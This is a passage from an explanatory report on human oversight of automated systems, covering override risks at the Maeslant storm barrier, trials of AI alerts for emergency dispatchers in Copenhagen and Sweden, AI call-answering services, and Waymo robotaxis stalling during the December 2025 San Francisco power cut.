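Analysts estimate the chance that the barrier will fail to close with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks this failure down into the smaller failures that could cause it. They use the tree to calculate minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would stop the barrier from closing. For example, one set might consist of a main pump and its backup both failing.

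The analysts add people only after this, using a separate model, OPSCHEP, that contains repair procedures and estimates of how often staff would fail to carry them out. If a procedure applies to a cut set, the analysts use it to reduce that cut set's probability. For example, if both pumps fail together once in 500 closures and staff fail to repair them in time once in 10 attempts, the combination stops the barrier once in 5,000 closures.

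Waasdorp thinks keeping the two models apart hides which causes of failure matter most, because the most likely cause in the tree may be easy to repair while a less likely one can't be repaired at all. The leading cause is currently the software that moves the dock doors, and its failure rate comes from an outdated estimating method. Moving that software up one reliability class would cut the calculated chance of failure by a fifth.

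A more basic weakness of the estimates for human repairs is that nobody has verified them. Experts could not properly review OPSCHEP because of the way it was built. Waasdorp chose to study this gap and two others, ageing parts and events that experts know too little about. Accounting for such gaps could raise the estimated chance of failure tenfold or lower it by up to half. For a barrier exactly at the legal limit, the result would be between 1 failure in 10 and 1 in 200. This range covers more than human repairs and rests partly on expert judgement, so it can't show that the team is unreliable. But it does mean that compliance with the law depends on numbers that nobody has checked well.

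The analysis also assumes that the chance of failure does not depend on the storm. This assumption is doubtful for repairs, since a technician may have to work outside in the dark during a gale.

### When an override helps and when it harms

A simple formula shows what people add and what they can take away:

*chance of failure = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × w*

Here p is the chance that the automatic closure fails, r is the share of those failures that the team repairs in time, and w is the chance that the team wrongly stops a closure that would have succeeded. The table uses invented numbers, with p set at 4%.

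| Failures repaired in time | Good closures wrongly stopped | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.0% |
| 85% | None | 0.6% |
| 50% | None | 2.0% |
| 85% | 1 in 200 | 1.1% |
| 85% | 1 in 28 | 4.0% |

With a good repair team, the barrier meets the legal limit of 1%. If the team repairs only half of the failures, the barrier exceeds the limit by a factor of two, so it matters that the repair rate is unverified. One wrongful override in 200 would also break the limit, and one in 28 would cancel the benefit of having a team.

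The result changes if people check only the decision to close. Suppose BOS decides wrongly once in 100,000 times. Even a team that caught every one of those errors would do more harm than good if it wrongly overruled BOS more often than that. If it did so once in 1,000 times, which is CGI's figure for human error, wrong decisions would become about a hundred times more likely. This is a good reason to let people repair the machinery but discourage them from overruling the computer.

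However, BOS can wrongly leave the barrier open even when its software works exactly as specified. The official standard allows storm forecasts to be wrong by up to 65 centimetres, and a forecast that is half a metre too low could keep BOS from closing the barrier. A target for software failures is little guide to how often this would happen. Another forecast and a human opinion would help most in such cases.

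It would make sense to let staff override BOS on weaker evidence when they want to close the barrier than when they want to keep it open. Stopping a closure puts the city at risk, while closing the barrier when BOS would leave it open mostly costs the port money, unless the river is high.

### The storm of November 2007

Staff intervened in that safer direction the first time the barrier closed for a storm. Rijkswaterstaat's *Verslag van de stormvloed van 9 november 2007 (SR88)* (2007) records that the barrier's manager had temporarily lowered the closing level so that the barrier would probably close at the forecast water levels. The gates began to leave their docks at 23:06 on 8 November. The sea peaked at 3.16 metres at Hoek van Holland, on the coast, at 02:40 on 9 November, and the barrier was fully open again by 21:35 that evening. An information officer at the barrier told H2O that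 low-lying quays in Rotterdam would otherwise have flooded.

Engineers disagree about whether this counts as an automatic closure. Wijbrans, Buve and colleagues (2008), in *Software Engineering with Formal Methods*, call it the system's first autonomous operation. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, count every closure before December 2023 as either a test or an intervention by the manager. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a person changed the number in the rule and the computer then applied the rule and ran the closure.

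Rijkswaterstaat also lowered the threshold to 2.60 metres in January 2018 to test the barrier in a real storm, Dutch Water Sector reported. Changing the threshold in advance avoids much of the danger of a late override. In 2007, forecasters could see on Monday that a storm surge was likely on Friday, which left days for discussion, and BOS still carried out the closure.

### The first closure at the normal threshold

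On 21 December 2023, Storm Pia became the first storm to make BOS close the barrier at its normal closing level. The times below come from Zijderveld and colleagues' report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 01:00 | BOS pages the team and predicts a closure at 20:10 |
| About 03:00 | The team is complete |
| 12:10 | The port receives an advance warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives a request to stop shipping |
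| 18:30 | Shipping signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates leave their docks |
| About 21:30 | Both gates rest on the riverbed |
| 22:20 | The sea peaks at 3.13 metres at Hoek van Holland |
| About 05:00 the next day | Shipping resumes |

Don de Bake, who led the closure, writes in the report that BOS controlled all of it and the team didn't need to intervene. He mentions no discussion of closing the barrier by hand before the computer acted. One would have been understandable, because the official forecast for Rotterdam that morning was exactly 3.00 metres and the rule requires more than 3.00 for a closure. But BOS makes its own calculation, and it had predicted the closing time 19 hours ahead and kept to it.

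Nobody can measure whether the closure was necessary. The water at Rotterdam reached only 2.44 metres, but that was with the barrier shut.

The team had plenty of time to question the decision but much less to repair a fault. The gates took about 80 minutes to close, and the sea peaked about 50 minutes after that. If the gates had stuck in their docks at 20:10, the team would have had roughly 50 minutes to free them and still close the barrier fully by the peak. Faults that appeared earlier, for example while the docks were filling, would have left more time.

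### A forecast of 2.99 metres

According to an unconfirmed story, BOS once cancelled a closure because the forecast was 2.99 metres. The official accounts of the 2007 and 2023 closures include no such cancellation, but the story is plausible because BOS can abandon its preparations when a new forecast no longer predicts extreme water levels.

A centimetre is small compared with the typical error in such a forecast. Between 1990 and 2004, the errors in storm forecasts for Hoek van Holland had a standard deviation of about 12 centimetres. If errors at Rotterdam are similar and equally likely in either direction, the water has a 47% chance of exceeding 3.00 metres when the forecast is 2.99, and a 53% chance when it is 3.01. BOS would leave the barrier open at the lower forecast and close it at the higher one.

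This doesn't make the rule bad. Any threshold has close cases, and the dikes can withstand water levels above 3.00 metres. A person who decided each close case individually might do no better, and would have to justify either closing the port or leaving it open. But a team that saw 2.99 metres on the screen while other forecasts were higher would have good reason to question the result, even though BOS had made no error.

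### Replacing the software

To question BOS, people need to know the reasons for its rules, and that knowledge is becoming scarce. In 2011 Rijkswaterstaat contracted Logica, now part of CGI, to maintain BOS until 2028. It did not invite competing bids because no other supplier could provide the necessary knowledge in time, according to Computable's *Logica beheert ict Europoortkering tot 2028* (2011). Goorden and colleagues report that too few people in industry still understand the formal languages of the 1990s. When they rebuilt part of the decision rules with a newer method, the documents listed the steps of a closure but often not the reasons for them, so they had to ask experts.

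BOS sends its commands to other control systems. One of these, BESW, controls the Maeslant barrier's equipment, and a system under it, BESL, controls the drives that move the gates. BESH controls the nearby Hartel barrier. Rijkswaterstaat planned to replace the hardware and software of BESL and BESH in a project called BEST2DO. The budget of 32 million euros included 15 years of maintenance.

In July 2023, the government's advisory body on IT projects, Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, reviewed the plan and called it unnecessarily risky (*Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO*, 2023). The reviewers could not trace any of the roughly 2,100 incidents at the barriers over 12 years to an error in the existing software, although they could obtain only a small part of the log files. They advised replacing the hardware but keeping the software unless it proved not reliable enough.

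They also doubted that anyone could specify a replacement well enough. The available documents left 77 questions about BESL unanswered and 15 about BESH. The system for testing new software did not match Rijkswaterstaat's own reconstruction of what the old software did, so a test might miss a difference between the old and new software. By then Rijkswaterstaat had paused the tender.

The clean record is good evidence that the software follows its instructions in ordinary use, which consists mostly of monthly tests and one trial closure a year. It is weaker evidence that the software would do so in a severe storm, because the barrier has rarely closed in one.

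Replacing BESW is a separate project. In a document for possible suppliers, Rijkswaterstaat (2025) planned to develop the replacement from 2025 to 2030 and then maintain it until 2045. An upgrade of BESW was already behind schedule by 2023, and according to the notice on TED, the delay had raised the barrier's chance of failure. Rijkswaterstaat added people to the team to compensate.

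## Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen: a trial of dispatchers and a machine

Nobody has verified how often staff at the Maeslant barrier would repair a failed closure, but a randomised trial in Copenhagen's emergency call centre measured how dispatchers respond to an AI model. The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The model analysed calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests, and the dispatchers decided what to do. The model recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers its alerts made no clear difference to how many arrests they recognised.

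In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) reviewed research published since January 2021 and found only two randomised trials. They had some concerns about bias in the Copenhagen trial and rated the risk of bias in the other, from Sweden, as high.

### Recognising an arrest by telephone

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood. The patient's chances improve if someone nearby starts chest compressions (CPR) before the ambulance arrives, and a dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which found that dispatchers recognise about 79% of arrests, with a range of 46% to 98% between studies. The most common obstacle is agonal breathing, the gasping that occurs in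 30% to 60% of arrests. Callers may describe it as snoring or weak breathing, and both callers and dispatchers often mistake it for normal breathing.

The Copenhagen model first turned speech into text. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a second program, a classifier, then estimated how likely the call was to concern a cardiac arrest. It updated this estimate every second, using everything said so far. If the estimate passed a preset threshold, the words "Suspect cardiac arrest" appeared on the dispatcher's main screen with no explanation. The dispatcher could ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a physician.

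### How the trial worked

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomised calls rather than dispatchers. Each time the model identified a suspected arrest, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The same dispatchers therefore handled calls in both groups, and they did not know whether the model was running unless an alert appeared.

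The centre received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the model processed only 169,049 of them because the servers were too small. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls with a suspected arrest and then excluded 4,588, leaving 654 confirmed arrests. Of the excluded calls, 4,283 were false alerts, where the national register showed no arrest. The rest included repeat calls about the same patient and calls where CPR had already begun.

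Leaving out false alerts makes sense if the question is whether dispatchers recognise more arrests, because those calls had no arrest to recognise. But without them, the comparison can't show whether false alerts misled dispatchers, which is the error automation bias would produce.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
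| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition had a P value of .15, meaning that if the alerts had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The alerts could still have helped. A rough calculation from the counts in the table gives a plausible range for their effect on recognition, from 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better.

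The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues chose its size to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the margin by which the model had outperformed dispatchers in an earlier study. But dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of arrests in the trial, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. That rate was high partly because the trial included only arrests that the model had recognised, which were evidently easier for people too. Across all the calls the model processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests.

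The alerts did not speed up recognition either, although they came early enough to do so. On average, dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one. They seem to have reached their conclusions independently of the alerts.

### More than four false alerts for each true one

A test's sensitivity is the share of real arrests that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other calls that it does not flag. A dispatcher cannot work out from these two figures alone how likely an alert is to be true, because that also depends on how common arrests are.

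Of the 169,049 calls, 1,110 were arrests and 167,939 were not. The model's sensitivity was 85.0%, so it flagged about 944 arrests. Its specificity was 97.4%, so it also flagged 2.6% of the other calls, or about 4,366. The share of alerts that were true was therefore

*944 ÷ (944 + 4,366) = 17.8%*

or about 4.6 false alerts for each true one. An error rate of 2.6% sounds low, but it applies to a group of calls 150 times larger than the group of arrests.

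| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Arrests flagged, approximately | 944 | 860 |
| False alarms, approximately | 4,366 | 670 |
| Share of alarms that were true | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The model detected about 84 more arrests than the dispatchers but also raised roughly 3,700 more false alarms. It was behaving as specified, using a threshold the developers had set.

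A stricter threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more arrests. Suppose, using invented figures, that it raised specificity to 99.2% and lowered sensitivity to 75%. The model would then raise about 1,340 false alerts instead of 4,366, and 38% of its alerts would be true, but it would miss about 111 more arrests. The trade-off itself is real, and *Machine learning can support dispatchers*, a retrospective study, reports a model's performance at several false-alarm settings.

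### Was it reasonable to ignore the alerts?

Dispatchers hear the call as well as seeing the alert, so the value of the alerts depends on how often the model is right when the dispatcher disagrees with it. Dispatchers made about 680 false alarms of their own, so even if all of these coincided with false alerts from the model, they correctly doubted at least 3,600 of its 4,283 false alerts. They failed to recognise 54 of the 654 confirmed arrests in the trial. These published figures suggest that when the model flagged an arrest and the dispatcher did not recognise one, the model was right only about once in 70 times.

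An individual dispatcher was therefore usually right to trust their own judgement. But the 54 arrests were real, and the alert was hidden in 32 of them and on the dispatcher's screen in the other 22.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated that, across the whole ambulance service, obeying every alert would have meant sending 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about three a day, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. In the other 2,764 false alerts, the patient got the full emergency response anyway. Many services might accept that many extra journeys, because a patient in cardiac arrest may otherwise get no CPR until the crew arrives. A service could require dispatchers to send an ambulance after every alert, or at least to ask again about the patient's breathing, whether or not they believe the alert. Managers could then decide in advance how many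 wasted journeys to accept.

Alert fatigue is a possible reason for the trial's result. People who get many false alerts tend to pay less attention to all of them, a problem that also affects control rooms with too many alarms. The trial did not measure alert fatigue, and the centre received only about five alerts a day, so the alerts' low accuracy seems a likelier cause than their number. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. They wish they had given the dispatchers more training, and they recommend raising the model's specificity.

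The model and the dispatchers also tended to be misled by the same things. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2023 analysis found that the arrests the Copenhagen system missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, or language barriers. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues list much the same obstacles for people. A model that depends on the caller's words is a weak check on a dispatcher who depends on them too, just as the three level sensors at Taum Sauk were a weak check on one another because they all came loose together.

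### What the trial can say about overriding an AI

Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial could reject the machine's advice by doing nothing. An on-the-loop system's decision stands unless the operator intervenes, so the trial can't show that people will step in when overruling a system requires action. The dispatchers may have been vigilant, or they may have carried on with their usual routine.

The trial also did not test how the absence of an alert affects dispatchers. The model raised no alert for about 166 arrests, and a dispatcher who has come to rely on alerts might find that reassuring. Calls were randomised only after the model suspected an arrest, so these calls were not part of the comparison. Blomberg and colleagues add that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and applied this to calls where the alert was hidden, which would make the two groups look more alike.

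The model dates from 2018 or earlier, and speech recognition and language models have improved greatly since, so its accuracy figures, including the 17.8%, are no guide to what a current system could achieve. But cardiac arrests are rare among emergency calls, so even a model that found every arrest and matched the dispatchers' specificity of 99.6% would have raised about 670 false alerts over the same calls, or roughly three for every five true ones.

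### Swedish dispatchers who asked for advice

The newer trial found a larger effect on behaviour. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied two Swedish dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024. When several low-priority patients were waiting and an ambulance became free, the dispatcher pressed a button to compare them. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient the model ranked most at risk. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who later had the worst vital signs.

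Dispatchers were correct in 68.3% of cases with the advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The result is only just statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning their method for filling in missing data can make it significant or not significant. The groups were also uneven in size, possibly because some dispatchers repeated the randomisation when they got no advice.

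Dispatchers followed the model in 80.9% of cases. Had they always followed it, 72.2% of decisions would have been correct, 3.9 percentage points more than were. The difference comes from the 19.1% of cases in which they overruled the model, so in those cases its choice was right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. This measure of correctness is imperfect, because vital signs don't capture everything that makes a patient's need urgent, and a dispatcher may have known something that the model did not.

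The colour of each alert also showed the model's confidence, red for high and orange for low. Following the model would have been correct in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. Dispatchers followed it about equally often in both, at 81.7% and 80.3%, so the colours did little to make them override the model more in the cases where it was more often wrong.

Dispatchers in Sweden may have accepted advice more readily because they had asked for it and had to choose someone anyway. In Copenhagen, dispatchers received the alert during a conversation without asking for it, and it was usually wrong.

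### AI that answers calls itself

Since these trials began, call centres have started using AI that speaks to callers directly, mostly on non-emergency lines. AVA, an assistant made by the American company Aurelian, has handled more than 200,000 non-emergency calls in Snohomish County, Washington, since late 2024, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. AVA also ranks the calls by urgency. In a test call about a parked car, it told the caller that a dispatcher would review the report.

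The sheriff's office in San Diego County introduced a similar system in March 2026. In its first week, it diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from dispatchers (Figueroa, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, 2026). Callers waited an average of 128 seconds for a dispatcher on one day, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. In Canada, Peel's police launched an AI voice assistant in July on a line that gets more than 273,000 calls a year (CityNews, *Peel police launch AI voice assistant for non‑emergency calls*, 2026).

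These systems transfer a call to a person when they can't interpret it, and Peel's also does so when it detects an emergency. That works if the AI detects that a call needs a person. A caller who says a relative is asleep and snoring strangely may be describing a cardiac arrest in words that sound harmless. Callers in Peel can ask for a person at any time, but those who don't realise it is an emergency have no reason to.

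Staff can also check calls afterwards. At Lake County 911 in Indiana, AVA answered more than 35,000 non-emergency calls in six months, and a staff member checks its work, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. That is about 190 calls a day. If each lasts three minutes, as the test call in Snohomish did, listening to them all would take more than nine hours, so a single reviewer would have to rely on summaries or samples. A review the next morning can correct a lost report about a barking dog, but it comes too late for a missed emergency.

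None of these agencies' accounts gives the number of mistakes the AI made or the share that staff caught. The research literature does not supply these figures either. In 11 of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, researchers developed models and tested them on past data, but none of these models was checked on independent data from elsewhere. A call centre could measure its AI's error rate by having dispatchers assess a random sample of recordings without seeing the AI's decisions, then comparing their assessments with those decisions.

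New Orleans also uses AI on a few emergency calls. OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a statement by the city's emergency call agency, explains that the tool answers only when all operators are busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. The tool asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. If the caller says yes, it tells them they may hang up unless they were involved or have more information. Any other answer sends them back to the queue for a person.

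Here the caller is the main check, and can catch an error immediately. But a caller who says yes after seeing a second crash round the corner might hang up before anyone learns of it. The agency says its compliance team has audited the tool heavily since 2023, but gives no results. Its director, Karl Fasold, told Axios that an AI error on a non-emergency line is an inconvenience, while on an emergency call "someone could die" (*No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*, 2026).

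Seattle's fire department has used AI software from the Danish company Corti on all emergency medical calls since December 2023 without telling the public, according to *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026). A person still answers each call. The Seattle Times found that the software prompts dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away, as quoted in *Seattle Uses AI To Triage, Divert 911 Calls Without Disclosure* (Crooks and Liars, 2026). Officials could not explain how they measure the software's success.

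A dispatcher who wrongly follows a Seattle prompt may delay an ambulance that a patient needs, whereas wrongly following a Copenhagen alert meant sending an unnecessary one. The Copenhagen result offers little reassurance because the trial did not compare how dispatchers responded to wrong advice.

A technology officer in Seattle's government warned the fire department in 2019 that AI could make bias worse in life-or-death decisions, and recommended precautions. Apparently, almost nothing was done about these, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). Experts now want the city to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation (FireRescue1's *Tech officer*, 2026). In September, officials were considering whether to track ambulance waiting times (FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor,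 AI-assisted 911 triage*, 2026). Tracking them would reveal delays, but to learn whether dispatchers catch bad prompts, the city would also have to record each prompt, the dispatcher's response and what turned out to be wrong with the patient.

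## Waymo in the San Francisco power cut: too many requests for human approval

Dispatchers in Copenhagen could disregard the AI and carry on with the call, but in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the road and waited for remote workers who were too busy to answer. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Software drives the cars, but in some situations it asks a remote worker to approve the next step. A power cut produced more of these requests than the staff could handle, and stationary cars got in the way of buses, an ambulance and fire crews.

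### The rule for dark traffic lights

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of the city. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then crosses in turn, and Waymo designed its cars to do the same. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also ask a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses its passenger service, that the car stays where it is until someone answers, and that this normally happens promptly.

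Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, most of them without trouble. Some lights had been out since noon, and the company noticed no significant problems for the first few hours. At about 17:00, requests for human approval rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars remained at intersections. Waymo suspended rides at 17:55 and began parking its cars or recalling them to depots.

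Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of at least two minutes that a car cannot end without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that was the number of events, about two per car. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the others, at least 63, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

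Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's account. The cars followed their specification, which relied on someone answering their requests promptly, as people had during smaller power cuts.

### What the city recorded

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the CPUC on behalf of the agency and the emergency services, counts 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight. There had been six the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late.

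Three incidents affected the fire department. At 14:20 the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other units. An ambulance that set out at 17:14 came across a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At about 17:40 another Waymo car stopped a fire crew on its way to a burning building near Chinatown.

Emergency dispatchers, who received 43% more calls than on an average day, phoned Waymo's line for first responders 31 times between about 15:00 and 20:00. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

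Waymo's account doesn't quite match the city's. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars by hand, while the city had records of at least four. Waymo dates the surge in requests to 17:00, but a car was already in the firefighters' way at 14:20. The city doesn't know why that car was there, so it may have stopped for some other reason. SFMTA acknowledges that its staff were too busy to log every incident and that it is hard to separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut.

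Waymo could fill some of the gaps but has been slow to do so. In January its representative refused to tell the CPUC how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later the company published the number of stoppages, but not how long they lasted. At a Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but again declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has for each car.

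### One cause, hundreds of requests

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. The number on duty on 20 December is not public, and neither is the number free to help San Francisco.

One remote worker can look after many cars because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 cars share 10 workers and each request takes a minute, so the team can answer 10 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request on average once every 100 minutes of driving, so the team receives about 4 a minute. Because the causes are unrelated, such as a badly parked van on one street and roadworks on another, more than 10 cars would need help at once only about 0.3% of the time.

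Now the power fails, and each car sends a request once in every 20 minutes of driving. That makes 20 requests a minute, twice what the team can answer, so the queue grows by almost 10 cars a minute at first. It stops growing eventually, because a waiting car sends no new requests. The number of cars standing still settles at

*cars in the fleet − (answers per minute × minutes of driving between requests)*

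which here is 400 − (10 × 20), or 200. If the result is zero or less, no lasting queue forms. The table varies the example.

| | Requests per minute at first | Answers per minute | Cars standing still | Minutes each one stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Power cut | 20 | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Power cut, 15 workers | 20 | 15 | 100 | 7 |
| Power cut, requests take twice as long | 20 | 5 | 300 | 60 |
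| Power cut, requests a quarter as frequent | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Testing one car would never reveal this problem. A single car at a dark signal gets its answer within a minute, and the check makes that crossing a little safer. The problem arises when many cars reach dark signals and request approval at the same time, and a larger fleet makes it worse unless the company also adds staff to answer the requests.

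The example leaves out that cars can block one another, as photographs showed robotaxis doing that evening. Approving a request from a car at the back of a line doesn't help until the car in front has moved, so the order in which staff answer requests matters as well as how many they answer. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith made this point in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and added that a poor system for sorting requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He was speculating, and he also considered whether the cars had lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. Waymo has since blamed the volume of requests.

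Waymo told the March hearing that the surge also slowed the telephone line for emergency crews. The power cut that stopped the cars therefore also delayed calls from people trying to get them moved.

### Who could have stepped in

Most remote workers could do little about the wider problem. They don't watch the cars continuously, but respond to a request from one car, which can reject their advice. Only a specialised team in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Workers who approved one dark crossing after another might have guessed that a whole district had lost power, but nothing Waymo has published suggests they could change the rule or recall the fleet.

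Waymo's managers could recall the fleet, and they had some warning. Traffic lights had been going dark since noon, and at about 15:00 the company began returning some cars to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle article carried by Mass Transit, reports that Waymo's press office told the Chronicle at 16:00 that the service was still running and staff were monitoring the situation. Managers had no automatic alert for a surge in requests about dark signals, and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes after the surge began.

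At 15:00 the cars were still crossing dark signals without much trouble, so the need to act then is easier to see in hindsight. A recall takes time, and cars returning to a depot probably had to cross more dark intersections on the way. The city received most of its reports between 18:00 and 20:00, after the suspension. Managers therefore needed to decide well before the streets filled up, based on a forecast of the request queue rather than its current length.

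Emergency crews could see which car was in the way but needed Waymo's help to move it. A firefighter first tries hand signals, then speaks to Waymo's staff through the car's outside microphone and speaker. If the staff can't move the car remotely, they can release it for the firefighter to drive. Each step after the first depends on someone at Waymo being free to respond. In the ambulance's case, city staff asked Waymo to move the car at 17:28 and phoned again at 17:55 to ask when its field team would arrive.

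Mayor Daniel Lurie could reach Waymo more directly, but fire crews can't depend on him to do so. At 17:46, while a dispatcher was on hold about the blocked fire crew, he texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the same car. She answered his first messages with a thumbs-up, and wrote at 20:24 that all the locations he had reported had been clear since before 19:00. In June 2025, too, dispatchers had called the line five times without success, and it took a text from the mayor to get a response.

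### Asking less often

Waymo's main remedy is for its cars to send fewer requests. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there receive this information and need less confirmation at dark signals. The company also gets an alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. In the queue example, cutting requests to a quarter removes the backlog, whereas hiring 50% more workers still leaves 100 cars in the road. The experts who investigated the Iberian blackout recommended automatic switching for a similar reason.

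William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the jams could have cleared if the cars had not needed human approval to proceed. Whether to remove that check depends on how often it prevents a mistake, which could be measured as the share of requests at dark signals where a worker correctly told the car to wait. Nobody outside Waymo appears to have that figure. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies he questioned in 2026 refused to disclose even how often remote workers help their cars.

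The check can also introduce errors. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. One case can't show that the checks do more harm than good, but it is a reason not to assume that human approval always improves safety. The 7,000 crossings can't show whether the checks improve safety overall either, because Waymo hasn't said how many of them a person approved.

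A car also needs somewhere safe to wait. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe state a car falls back on. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they can't reach a remote worker in time. Smith wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for this state, so that pausing in a traffic lane would not qualify. Such a minimum would help whatever the cause of the delay, although a car in the middle of a jammed intersection may be unable to reach the kerb.

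The blackout setting, by contrast, addresses only one cause of many cars stopping at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymo cars sitting behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Traffic had again stopped many cars at once, this time without a citywide power cut.

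### Proof of readiness for an earthquake

San Francisco expects a major earthquake, which could knock out traffic signals and phone networks, block roads and start gas fires at the same time. Koopman argues that after the December power cut, regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

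Backup staff would have helped in December, but they would be no use if the network failed, because no answers would reach the cars. Smith has called for emergency planning that covers lost communications as well as overwhelmed remote workers and retrieval crews. Without a network, cars would need to get out of the way by themselves, or crews on the spot would need to be able to move them without first contacting the company.

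SFMTA has asked that every company write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, and test it with them in tabletop exercises and, if the agencies ask, on the road. This seems reasonable. An exercise that cuts the remote connection to a few dozen cars would show how many stop in a traffic lane and how long it takes to clear them, though no exercise can prove that a fleet will cope with an earthquake. SFMTA also wants data on where past stoppages happened and how long they lasted, because it's hard to judge a plan without this data.

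### What regulators had done by late 2026

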